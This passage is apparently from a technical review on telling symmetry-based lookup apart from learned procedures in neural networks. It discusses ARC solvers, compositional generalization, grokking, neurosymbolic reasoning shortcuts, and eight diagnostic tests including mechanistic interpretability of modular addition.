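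HRM and TRM handle these symmetries with up to 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle. The training data includes the evaluation puzzles' example pairs, but not the answers to their test inputs. At test time, the network solves the transformed versions of the test input, reverses the transformation on each answer and submits the two most common results. SE-RRM has the colour symmetry built in, so it trains only on the eight rotations and reflections. The scores below are for the public evaluation puzzles.

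| Solver | Transformed copies per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 1,000 | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 1,000 | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| SE-RRM | 8 | 45.3% | 7.1% |

The differences between TRM and SE-RRM are well within the margin of error, but the symmetry let SE-RRM reach a similar score with far fewer copies. When Freinschlag and colleagues gave TRM all of SE-RRM's settings, it scored 32.3% on ARC-AGI-1, 13 points below SE-RRM. Some of that gap may come from SE-RRM's additional attention layers. On ARC, SE-RRM's colour symmetry is exact only at the start of training, because the network can learn to treat particular colours differently in puzzles that require it.

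ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, examined HRM in August 2025. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives HRM's scores as 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained in the same way, came within about 5 points of HRM on the public puzzles. Going from one round to eight mattered much more, doubling the score.

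ARC Prize also trained HRM on only the example pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles. It still scored 31%, compared with 41% when it also trained on 560 other puzzles. Most of the score therefore came from learning each evaluation puzzle's own rule from transformed copies of its examples. The test answers were not in the training data, so this isn't leakage. But when HRM answers, it receives only the test input and a code identifying the puzzle and its transformation, not the examples, so it must have learned during training what the code stands for. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that replacing TRM's code with a blank or random one reduced its accuracy to zero. These scores are therefore evidence that training can extract a rule from a few examples, but not that the trained network can infer a new puzzle's rule from its examples.

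A modest number of votes may provide most of the benefit of voting, which would explain why the two studies seem to disagree about it. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* found that voting over 1,000 samples raised TRM's first-attempt accuracy by 10.75 points compared with a single answer. ARC Prize, which compared larger votes with smaller ones, found that transformed copies mattered more in training than in the vote. Adding training copies also had diminishing returns. HRM came close to its best score with 300 copies per puzzle, and within 4% of it with 30.

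The TRM paper won first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC contest. According to ARC Prize, the contest's highest-scoring entry got 24.0% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about three times TRM's score on the public ones.

### A solver that trains on a single puzzle

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) built more symmetry into a network and gave it much less data. Their solver, CompressARC, has only 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, with the answer removed. Its built-in symmetries cover colour changes, rotations, flips and reordering of the examples.

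The network turns random numbers into a complete set of grids for the puzzle, including the missing one. Training adjusts the weights and the distribution of the random numbers so that the network reproduces the known grids, with a penalty for each bit of information the random numbers carry. The network's version of the missing grid is the answer. The idea is that the shortest description of the known grids will probably contain the real rule, which will then fill in the missing grid correctly.

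Symmetry gives some descriptions a smaller penalty than others. Before training, the network treats red and blue alike, and left and right alike. A puzzle can still have a rule that moves objects to the right, but the random numbers must then carry the information that distinguishes right from left, which adds to the penalty.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, after about 20 minutes of training on each. It had no answers from other puzzles to store, so a symmetric lookup would have scored nothing. A U-Net, a standard network for images, scored 0.75% when it trained only on the example pairs of each puzzle. Symmetry is only one difference between the two, because CompressARC also has the penalty on information and operations designed for ARC, such as moving a pattern by one cell. Liao and Gu used the benchmark's training puzzles to help design these operations.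 The architecture therefore contained some of the knowledge needed for the 20% before training began, and that knowledge went well beyond the symmetries.

A model can also reach that score without built-in symmetry. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, an ordinary transformer with no built-in colour or rotation symmetry scored 21.0% on the same benchmark, but it trained on transformed copies of hundreds of puzzles.

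## Equivalences that a model learns instead of having built in

That transformer learned its symmetries from transformed copies that researchers deliberately added to its training data. A dataset can also contain equivalent items that nobody put there on purpose, and a network with no built-in symmetry can learn to exploit them. A high held-out score can therefore be misleading for any architecture.

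### New programs that compute old functions

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to run simple programs on strings of letters. Each program applies several functions in a set order, and the test uses orders that did not occur in training. The six functions include sort (put the letters in alphabetical order), filter (keep only the vowels) and shift (replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet).

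Applying familiar operations in a new order may compute a function the model has already learned. Sorting the letters of "gu​itar" gives "agirtu", and filtering that to keep only the vowels leaves "aiu". Filtering first gives "uia", which sorting also turns into "aiu". The two orders agree on every string, so a model that has learned one has also learned the correct outputs for the other. Order does matter when filtering is combined with shifting, which replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Filtering "guitar" and then shifting gives "vjb", but shifting first gives "hvjubs", whose only vowel is "u".

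Pruthi and colleagues call two programs composition equivalent if they give the same output for every input under consideration. For each split they then measure

δ = (test programs equivalent to at least one training program) / (all test programs).

This measure corresponds to c, the share of covered test items, but uses classes of equivalent programs instead of orbits. The classes come from running the programs on 1,000 random strings and linking any two whose outputs matched at least 1% of the time. Programs joined by a chain of links form one class. The 720 possible orders of all six functions fell into only 14 classes.

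The table shows results for a direct model, which trains only on the final output of each program. The last row divides the accuracy by δ, which gives the highest average accuracy the model could have had on test programs with an equivalent in the training set.

| Test programs with an equivalent in training (δ) | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test programs | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |
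| Highest possible average on those with an equivalent | – | 31% | 20% | 37% | 64% | 78% |

With no equivalents in training, the model failed almost completely. But the last row is still well below the 100% that exact built-in symmetry would guarantee, because this model had to learn each equivalence and often didn't. Many of the equivalences hold for only some strings, and in a related experiment the model needed four or five members of a class in training before it could handle the rest.

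The test score depends heavily on how equivalence is defined. When Pruthi and colleagues counted two programs as equivalent only if they agreed on 95% of strings, the model scored 84% on a test set that supposedly had no equivalents in training. With the 1% threshold, the score in the same set of runs was 4%. Someone who removed only near-exact equivalents would have concluded that the model could run new programs.

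The split by class may exaggerate the effect, because programs in the same class tend to end with the same functions, so withholding a class can also withhold certain endings. Pruthi and colleagues found separately that accuracy falls when functions appear in positions where they were rare during training.

A second experiment avoids this problem by replacing the string functions with six random substitution tables, each of which exchanges every letter for another. Different orders of the tables then almost always compute different functions, so a random split contains no equivalents. Direct models scored 0% on unseen orders of two to six tables, although they had fitted every training order.

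Adding a step that does nothing made the scores nearly perfect. Six tables and one such step can be arranged in 5,040 ways, but moving the empty step never changes the result, so the arrangements form 720 classes of seven. With 80% of the arrangements in training, the formula for random splits predicts that 1 − 0.2⁶, or 99.99%, of the held-out arrangements have an equivalent in training. The transformer learned to ignore the empty step from the data, not because its design required it, and the resulting score looked like an ability to combine familiar functions in new ways.

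Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that direct models fail on programs that compute a new function is too general. With two tables there are only 30 orders, 24 of them in training, and a model might need many more examples to learn how to combine functions. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), a direct model trained on 250 of 625 combinations handled unseen ones. Each combination paired one of 25 symbol substitutions with one of 25 rearrangements of the symbols, so different combinations computed different functions.

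Step-by-step models, which learn to write down the result after each function, did much better. They were nearly perfect on unseen orders in every random split, including the one with substitution tables and no equivalents. But when the test programs had more or fewer functions than the training programs, these models did well only if the difference was small. On the string functions, they also sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results. This never happened with the substitution tables, where there are no equivalences to exploit.

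Large language models show a similar effect. The programming benchmark LiveCodeBench includes different people's solutions to the same problem, which compute the same function with different code. Pruthi and colleagues picked nine functions with six solutions each and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3-8B to predict what programs output. They put four of the six solutions in the fine-tuning data for none, five or all nine of the functions. Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially as more functions were included, but hardly at all for functions with no solution in the fine-tuning data. The effect remained when they replaced the function names with random strings. Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only cause, because they couldn't control for other similarities between the solutions.

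Equivalent items can also enter a model's training data by accident. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many items in the training data of the language model Olmo 3 that meant the same as benchmark questions but were worded differently, even though its developers had tried hard to remove duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such rewordings raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a control benchmark stayed flat. However, training on rewordings of one set of programming problems also improved scores on another set.

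### Interchangeable parts of an input

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies equivalences between parts of an input instead of whole programs. It defines two fragments as functionally equivalent if they appear in at least k shared contexts in the training data and lead to the same answer every time. The coverage of a training set is the set of inputs that a model can reach from the training inputs by swapping equivalent fragments, once or repeatedly.

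Suppose a model learns facts about people whom the data describes only indirectly.

| Training input | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ann's mother, birthplace | Lima |
| Ben's boss, birthplace | Lima |
| Ann's mother, employer | The zoo |
| Cleo's neighbour, employer | The zoo |
| Cleo's neighbour, pet | A parrot |

With k = 1, "Ann's mother" and "Ben's boss" are equivalent because they share a birthplace, and "Ann's mother" and "Cleo's neighbour" are equivalent because they share an employer. Swapping "Ben's boss" for "Ann's mother" gives the zoo as the employer of Ben's boss, and a second swap, to "Cleo's neighbour", gives a parrot as the pet. The car that Ben's boss drives is outside the coverage because no one's car appears in the data.

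These answers are right only if the three descriptions refer to the same person, but two people can easily both come from Lima. Chang and colleagues used random tables with 50 symbols, where such coincidences are common. For every pair of fragments with the same hidden value, there are about 49 pairs with different values, and each of those pairs agrees by chance in one context out of 50. About half of all agreements in a single context are therefore accidental. If fragments have to agree in two contexts, the accidental share falls to about 2%.

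This may help explain their main result. With 5,000 training examples, every test item that combined familiar parts was already inside the coverage for k = 1. But even with 10,000 examples, a transformer was slow to learn items with weak evidence and learned items with evidence from more contexts much faster. On items outside the coverage, it stayed at chance, about 2%, however long it trained.

An orbit and a coverage set both identify inputs whose answers follow from stored ones, but they can contain different inputs. In modular addition, replacing one number with another always changes the sum, so no two numbers are interchangeable and a training set covers only itself. Training on 17 + 48 doesn't cover 48 + 17, although both are in the same orbit under swapping. Chang and colleagues therefore treat the use of commutativity as a separate way to generalize. By contrast, their random tables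 have many interchangeable fragments but no symmetry to build into a model.

An orbit is also known before training, whereas coverage depends on which examples are in the training set, and the network still has to learn each substitution. Chang and colleagues proved that a learner relying on coverage needs a number of examples that grows like n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), where n is the number of symbols. The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for k = 2. The architecture made little difference to how much data was needed. The exponent stayed about the same for transformers with 68 million to 1.5 billion weights, and Mamba, a different kind of network, also fell within the predicted range.

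Learned substitutions can fail where the intended procedure would not. In one task, the second symbol affected the answer both through the hidden value and directly, so two fragments with the same hidden value were interchangeable only if they also had the same second symbol. The transformer did poorly under conditions that gave perfect results on the simpler task, even with nearly all possible combinations in training. After 36,000 passes through the data it reached 96%, but it still represented the same hidden value differently depending on the second symbol, so a high score again did not mean that the network had found the intermediate step the task was built around.

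### Does acquiring symmetry cause grokking?

Hwang and Park argue that acquiring the symmetries of a task drives grokking, the late jump in held-out accuracy. On their account, a network first memorises its training data. It then acquires the symmetries, and held-out accuracy rises. Finally, its representation of the inputs settles into a simple shape, such as a circle for modular addition.

They use the word "symmetry" broadly. For addition, it covers commutativity and associativity, the rule that (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). For distances in a graph, it means that distances add up along a shortest path. For comparisons of age or height, it means that if A ranks below B and B ranks below C, then A ranks below C. Apart from commutativity, these rules connect the answers to several questions instead of transforming one input.

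Hwang and Park measured how much each network's predictions violated these rules in 20 runs per task. Runs with violations below a certain level had perfect test accuracy, and runs above it mostly did not. As with commutativity alone, this correlation proves little, because a perfectly accurate network satisfies every true rule of its task. The main text describes the level as a predictor of success, but the appendix counts a run as successful only once it has reached 100% accuracy, so the level may only separate networks that have already generalized from those that haven't. Low violation doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a network that always answers 0 obeys both rules of addition.

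The interventions are stronger evidence. Penalizing violations sped up generalization in all three kinds of task, and it worked better than penalties that encourage a simple representation. A network trained on 80% of the addition table without weight decay still generalized, so weight decay isn't necessary, and the penalty shortened the wait for generalization by up to a factor of 100.

However, a penalty for violating associativity, like the one for commutativity, can also supply missing answers. Suppose the training set contains 17 + 40 = 57, 40 + 8 = 48 and 57 + 8 = 65. Then

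17 + 48 = 17 + (40 + 8) = (17 + 40) + 8 = 57 + 8 = 65,

and anyone who knows the rule can fill in 17 + 48 without knowing how to add. Hwang and Park used 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. There are 111 useful ways to split the second number like this, and each works if all three sums are in the training set, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. So about 95% of the held-out sums follow from just three training sums, and commutativity brings in nearly all the others. Hwang and Park don't specify whether the penalty compares held-out pairs. If it does, it pushes the network towards answers that the training data and the rules already determine.

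The interventions therefore show that teaching a network these rules speeds up generalization, but they don't show that ordinary networks generalize because they learn the rules. For commutativity alone, networks with the rule built in are evidence against this stronger claim. The MLP that Manir and Rupa trained never violated commutativity, yet its test accuracy stayed near 20% for thousands of steps. Associativity, which places more constraints on how sums relate to one another, remains a better candidate explanation.

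Experiments that changed the training data also gave mixed results. The swapped copies that Park and colleagues added reduced the time to grok multiplication from about 32,800 steps to 7,400 with 5,000 training pairs, but made no clear difference for x² + y² + x + y with 6,000 pairs. Salah and Yevick removed mirror images and also pairs whose numbers differed by 1, 2, 5 or 8. Their network then failed to grok when trained on half of the remaining pairs, but reached 98.4% when trained on 80% of them, again without seeing both orders of any sum.

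Another explanation, from *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), is that a network at first behaves much like a kernel method, with its internal features almost fixed, and that the late jump in generalization comes when those features start to change. The paper proves that such a method needs a constant fraction of the whole addition table to generalize. Changing the size of the starting weights removed the delay between fitting and generalizing, but generalization then took longer overall. Hwang and Park found that their penalty helped across a range of starting sizes. This explanation of when the features change is compatible with the earlier one of what they change into.

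### Right answers from misread digits

A model can get the right answer by misreading the input, as well as by retrieving a stored answer. This is a particular concern in neurosymbolic systems, where a neural network recognises concepts in the input and fixed rules compute the answer from them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where such a system predicts the right labels but attaches the wrong meanings to its concepts. For example, a driving system that must stop for both pedestrians and red lights can confuse the two without increasing its training error. The paper points out that label accuracy can't distinguish such a system from a correct one.

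The training examples partly determine whether a shortcut is possible. In the MNIST-Half task, a network sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 still gets 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6 right. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) counts three readings of the digits that satisfy all four sums in the training data, only one of which is intended. If the training data includes every pair of digits from 0 to 9, only the correct reading fits, as *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes.

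*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If some relabelling of the concepts leaves every rule satisfied, we can't tell from the labels which version the network has learned. That paper applies the same relabelling to every part of the input. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu allows a different relabelling for each part, which is necessary when, for example, one part is a colour and another is a shape.

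Xu's three layers are easiest to see for two digits that add up to 2. The possible pairs are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0).

- What symmetry permits: if each position can have its own relabelling, some relabelling turns any of these pairs into any other while keeping the sum at 2. If both positions must share one relabelling, (1, 1) can't become (0, 2), because equal digits stay equal.
- What the architecture realizes: a single network that reads both digits makes the same systematic misreadings in both positions. Two separate networks can make different ones.
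- What optimization selects: training may produce only some of the misreadings that the first two layers allow, or none.

To find out what training selects, Xu trained ten networks on sums and ten on products, using random pairs of handwritten digits and only the final answer as feedback. Xu then tested each network on the same 2,000 items. The networks trained on sums never got an answer right while misreading the digits, but those trained on products did so 94 times in 20,000 trials, always when the product was 0.

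A shared relabelling can't turn all the digit pairs for an answer into one another when the answer is an even sum from 2 to 16 or one of the products 0, 4, 9, 16 and 36. These thirteen answers are the ones where a misreading could preserve the result without being a relabelling. Twelve of them produced no such errors in 12,000 trials, so the symmetry analysis alone predicted these errors poorly.

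The arithmetic of zero explains the exception. If one digit is 0, the network can misread the other as anything and the product stays 0. Any other product needs two errors that cancel out, such as reading 2 × 6 as 3 × 4. Training also does little to correct a misreading next to a zero. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the network assigns to each digit being 0, its probability for a product of 0 is

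1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

With p₁ = 0.99, this is at least 0.99 whatever the network makes of the second digit.

Xu repeated the experiment with a separate perception network for each digit, which allows different relabellings in the two positions. These networks made 101 such errors on products, again all at 0, and the twelve other answers again had none. The only exception in the rerun was a 2 and a 7 read as a 7 and a 2, which left the sum at 9. When Xu changed the multiplication rule so that 7 acted as zero, all 33 errors occurred at 7. The location of the errors depended on the rule, and the architecture had no visible effect.

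Chance also accounts for many of the misreadings that still gave the right product. If the networks had misread each digit independently at their actual error rates, they would have made about 6.2 such errors per run, nearly all where the product was 0, compared with the observed 9.4. The networks got 97.5% of the products right and read both digits correctly 97.0% of the time, so the product score overstated their reading accuracy by only half a point.

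The discrepancy was much larger in a task where the label was only whether two objects matched in colour, shape and material. Swapping the names "red" and "blue" throughout doesn't affect whether two objects match, so a network can't learn from this label which colour is which. In 67% of trials with matching pairs, the networks described two matching objects but got at least one attribute wrong. Xu used synthetic inputs with enough noise to make such errors frequent. The architecture again made little difference. Networks that shared their perception between the two objects made 10,154 of these errors in 15,000 trials, and networks with separate perception for each object made 10,069.

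## Tests that separate symmetry from a learned mechanism

The eight tests below help determine whether a network's held-out accuracy comes from symmetry and stored answers or from a learned procedure. They are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first three need no retraining, and the last can be a research project in itself.

The tests in this section all use the same example. A network with built-in swap symmetry trains on half of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97, then gets 65% of the other half right.

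### Test 1: Check the symmetries on random weights

To test whether a symmetry is built in, one can give the network random weights and compare its outputs for an input and a transformed copy. The test should cover every symmetry the architecture seems to guarantee, using many inputs and several sets of weights. If the outputs always match as the symmetry requires, apart from rounding errors, the symmetry is built in. If they match only after training, the network has learned it. For example, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that networks trained to combine rearrangements of objects became approximately equivariant in each input, although nothing in the architecture enforced this.

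The comparison should use all the output scores, not just the chosen answer, because untrained networks like those of Kvinge and colleagues tend to give every input the same answer and so seem to have every symmetry. The test should also randomise weights that normally start at zero. A position code that starts at zero has no effect until training changes it, so a transformer could pass the check and lose the symmetry later.

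A description of the architecture is not enough to establish that a network ignores the order of its inputs. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a one-layer transformer learned subtraction modulo 97 even without the position codes that mark input order. A network that always gave the same answer when the two numbers were swapped, as in 48 − 17 and 17 − 48, could get at most 50.5% of that table right. The transformer could probably tell the numbers apart because the second came last in the input, where the network produces its answer, and so played a different role from the first.

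### Test 2: Count the covered test items

Converting every item to its canonical form makes it possible to count the test items whose canonical form also occurs in the training set. In the example, these make up about 49.5% of the test items.

If the share is close to zero, symmetry and stored answers can't explain a high score. If it is close to 100%, the test set can't distinguish a learned procedure from a symmetric lookup, however well the network does.

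The count depends on choosing the right symmetry group. The canonical form has to allow for every combination of the built-in symmetries. If an image network is invariant to quarter turns and mirror images, searching separately for rotated copies and mirrored copies would miss a picture that is both rotated and mirrored. Choosing too large a group counts distinct examples as copies. The cleaned graph datasets, for example, lost molecules that shared a pattern of bonds but had different atoms.

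An exact count also misses near copies and any equivalences the network has learned from data. For rotations by any angle, exact copies almost never occur, so the count needs a tolerance. The test for preferred orientations can show whether rotated copies are likely. Researchers should also check that the covered items have the answers the symmetry predicts, because coverage lowers the score where they don't.

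### Test 3: Score covered and new items separately

Papers should report accuracy on covered items, accuracy on new items, and the score of a symmetric lookup on the same split. If a paper gives only the overall score, a reader can often estimate these numbers. The table does this for the example, assuming the network gets every covered pair right.

| | Test pairs | Network's right answers | Network's accuracy | Symmetric lookup |
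|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 2,328 | 2,328 | 100% | 100% |
| New | 2,377 | 730 | 31% | 1% |
| All | 4,705 | 3,058 | 65% | 50% |

Guessing would get about 25 of the new pairs right, and the network got about 730, so it must have learned something beyond the swap. But it still fails on more than two thirds of the new pairs, so this doesn't show that it can add. Either a partly formed general procedure or a rule that works only for some numbers could produce 31% accuracy. Sorting the right answers by the numbers added and by their sum would help distinguish the two.

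The estimate for new pairs depends on how well the network fitted its training data. If it was right on only 90% of the training pairs, exact symmetry implies about 90% on the covered pairs too, and the estimate rises to 41%. If the network isn't exactly symmetric, a score of 65% is compatible with anything from 31% to 100% on new pairs, and the only way to find their accuracy is to score them separately from the covered pairs.

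New items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to symmetry. In graph datasets, for instance, small graphs are more likely to have copies. Scoring a model without the symmetry on the same two groups shows roughly how much the groups differ in difficulty.

### Test 4: Retrain on an orbit-disjoint split

Researchers can retrain the model on an orbit-disjoint split, where no test item is a transformed copy of a training item, and compare its test accuracy with the original model's accuracy on new items. If the retrained model still scores well above chance, the training method can produce a model that works without having seen transformed copies of the test items.

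An orbit-disjoint training set can contain less useful data than a random one with the same number of examples. In the example, the random half of the table contains about 3,540 distinct pairs, ignoring order. An orbit-disjoint training set of the same size, 4,704 examples, contains both orders of each pair, so it has only about 2,376 distinct pairs. The second order gives a swap-symmetric network no new information, so switching to the orbit-disjoint set would remove a third of the network's useful data.

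A fairer version trains on one order of each of 3,540 distinct pairs and tests on the other 1,213 pairs. The order should be chosen at random for each pair, unlike in Salah and Yevick's experiment, so that no weights go almost untrained. If the network isn't exactly symmetric, running both versions is best, because the second order may carry some information.

A score near chance doesn't prove that the original network relied on copies. The new training set may be slightly too small for the network to generalize, or the run may have stopped before grokking. Trying several training sizes and longer runs helps rule out these explanations. The test also trains a different network, so it shows what the training method can do, not what the network that scored 65% had learned.

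### Test 5: Freeze the encoder at random weights

The random-encoder control should change only the encoder's weights. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), a study of speech and audio models, built its controls from the trained models' configuration files alone, so each control differed from its trained counterpart only in training. If the frozen random encoder does about as well as the trained one, as with CoRelNet on the basic same/different tasks, the score is no evidence that the encoder learned anything useful. If it does much worse, training the encoder probably mattered.

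The result can depend on which parts of the model stay frozen. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) froze the middle layers of a small transformer and trained different combinations of the remaining parts on addition modulo 199, where chance accuracy is 0.5%.

| Parts that training adjusted | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
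| Output layer | 47.9% | 0.4% |
| Input codes | 68.3% | 1.2% |
| Number codes and output layer | 100% | 100% |

In the network with trained input codes and a trained output layer, training had arranged the codes for the numbers in circles, as it does in fully trained networks. The 100% therefore doesn't show that random layers can add by themselves. The score also depended on the network's size. With 16 values per position instead of 1,024, it fell to 1.3%, while a fully trained network of the same size scored 97.2%.

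A control can also fail for a trivial reason, such as uncentred inputs. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) trained agents to play the video game Pong. On unaltered screens, no agent with a frozen encoder reached a score of 18 within 50 million steps. When the screen values were centred, these agents reached 18 about as early as agents with a trained encoder did on unaltered screens. But centring also helped the agents with a trained encoder, so on centred screens the agents with a frozen encoder still needed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many steps.

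The dataset and the component that reads the encoder's output can also change the result. In *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (2026), pretraining one encoder added 16.2 points on one dataset and 4.3 on another. With a different classifier reading the encoder, the gains were 13.9 and 2.7 points. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) found that a pretrained model of brain recordings scored 0.836 on one task, against 0.835 for its counterpart with random weights, but 0.687 against 0.633 on another. Those comparisons used a single set of random weights, and using several would make the control more convincing.

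### Test 6: Remove the symmetry, or add it

One test is to train a version of the network without the symmetry, for example by giving each input position its own weights, and compare the two versions on covered and new items. If removing the symmetry lowers accuracy only on covered items, its main effect was to let the network reuse an answer stored for one order when it saw the other. If accuracy on new items falls too, the symmetry was also helping the network learn, perhaps by making better use of the data. If neither falls, the network didn't need the symmetry built in. The reverse experiment adds the symmetry to a network that lacks it.

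Such changes to the symmetry usually also alter the number of weights and the best training settings, so each version needs its own tuning. In the Sudoku experiments, for instance, new settings raised SE-RRM's score far more than exact symmetry did.

A network with the wrong structure built in makes a good control. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) studied transformers that add numbers using periodic patterns. They gave some networks sine and cosine features at five chosen frequencies, others the same kind of features at five random frequencies, and others none. If the random frequencies had helped just as much, the improvement could not have come from the choice of frequencies. A network with built-in symmetry should likewise be compared with one built around an equally large group of transformations that doesn't match the task.

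### Test 7: Add items where the symmetry doesn't help

Some added items should have no transformed copy in the training set. These can be new orbits or, better, whole patterns absent from training, like the shape sequences CoRelNet had to handle. For other added items, the symmetry should give the wrong answer.

On items where the symmetry does not hold, the kind of mistake is more informative than the error rate. Suppose a network trains on addition and subtraction modulo 97, with a symbol for the operation, and has stored 48 − 17 = 31. The right answer to 17 − 48 is 66. If the network answers 31, it has probably copied the answer from the other order. If its wrong answers seldom match the answers to the reversed questions, it is making some other mistake.

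A task where order usually matters, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects, offers a similar check. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained networks that solved this task almost perfectly, so reusing answers from the opposite order can't explain their success. But this result applies only to those networks, and a similar network trained on addition may still reuse answers in this way.

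An exactly symmetric network has to get some of these items wrong, whatever else it has learned, so its failures on them only confirm the symmetry. Only the items with no transformed copy are informative about it. Even those can be an unfair test if they differ from the training data in some other way, as the 4×4 Sudokus did for networks that read the grid as one long row.

### Test 8: Look for the mechanism inside the network

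The best-known example of this approach is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer did addition modulo 113 after training on 30% of the addition table. The model used learned position codes, so swap symmetry was not built in.

The network turns numbers into angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which together give a point on a circle, and does the same for b. Its middle layers then combine the two points using

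cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching formula for sin(w(a + b)). Finally, the output layer gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). This is highest when c is the correct sum, because the angle is then zero and its cosine is 1.

With k = 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a turn. That puts 17 at 12/113 of a turn and 48 at 107/113. Adding them gives 119/113, or 6/113 past a full turn, which is where 65 lies. But 57 and 73 are only 1/113 of a turn away from 65, so their cosines are 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only 65 gets the maximum at all of them. At frequency 35, for example, 57 and 73 are nearly half a turn away from 65, so their cosines are −0.99.

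This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the output and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answers. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. The network's correct predictions therefore depended on the periodic part of its output.

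Since cos(w(a + b)) depends only on the sum, the finished mechanism obeys both the swap and the trade rule. Training produced these symmetries in this network, but in an architecture with the trade rule built in, finding them would not be evidence of learning.

#### Following the mechanism during training

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to define two further measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the output terms for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five frequencies, plus a constant, remain. It falls as the mechanism becomes able to solve the task without help from memorised answers.
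- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are missing and everything else remains. Memorised answers don't depend much on a few frequencies, so excluded loss is low while the network relies on memory and rises as it comes to rely on the mechanism.

During the first 1,400 training steps, the network memorised its training data, and excluded loss fell along with training loss. From then until about step 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay was removing the memorised solution. A poor test score at step 9,000 would have been weak evidence that the network lacked a general mechanism, because most of the mechanism already existed.

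Both measures rely on frequencies identified in the trained network and apply only to this kind of task. Different networks also learn somewhat different solutions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes two-layer networks that take a majority vote among frequencies, each of which gives a noisy indication of the sum. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) cites work in which first-layer neurons follow simpler waves than Nanda and colleagues proposed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, about the broader family of such methods, that experiments are needed to show that a network uses an algorithm, even when a theorem proves the algorithm correct.

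Failing to find a mechanism doesn't show that none exists. For multiplication modulo 97, Furuta and colleagues found that the network used all frequencies about equally. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead analyses multiplication by writing each non-zero number as a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. Multiplying numbers then means adding their exponents, and a pattern that looks complicated in the usual number order may be simple when the numbers are ordered by exponent.

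Finding a mechanism also does not show that it produces every answer. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained networks on modular arithmetic with some wrong answers in the training data. A network could memorise the wrong answers and still score 100% on the test set. The researchers could identify the neurons responsible for memorising. Removing those neurons made the network more accurate on the correct data and worse at reproducing the wrong answers.

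### Two explanations for the same task

Even a detailed explanation of a network with perfect test accuracy can be wrong or incomplete. Two teams studied networks of the same design that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, and they disagreed about which algorithm the networks used.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Each rearrangement can be represented by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to performing one rearrangement after another. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer.

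Stander and colleagues repeated the set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in one simple case involving only the numbers 1 and −1. They concluded that the network sorts rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as all those that move object 1 to place 5. A typical neuron is inactive if the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular class, so activity in that neuron rules the class out. Together, the 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify the answer.

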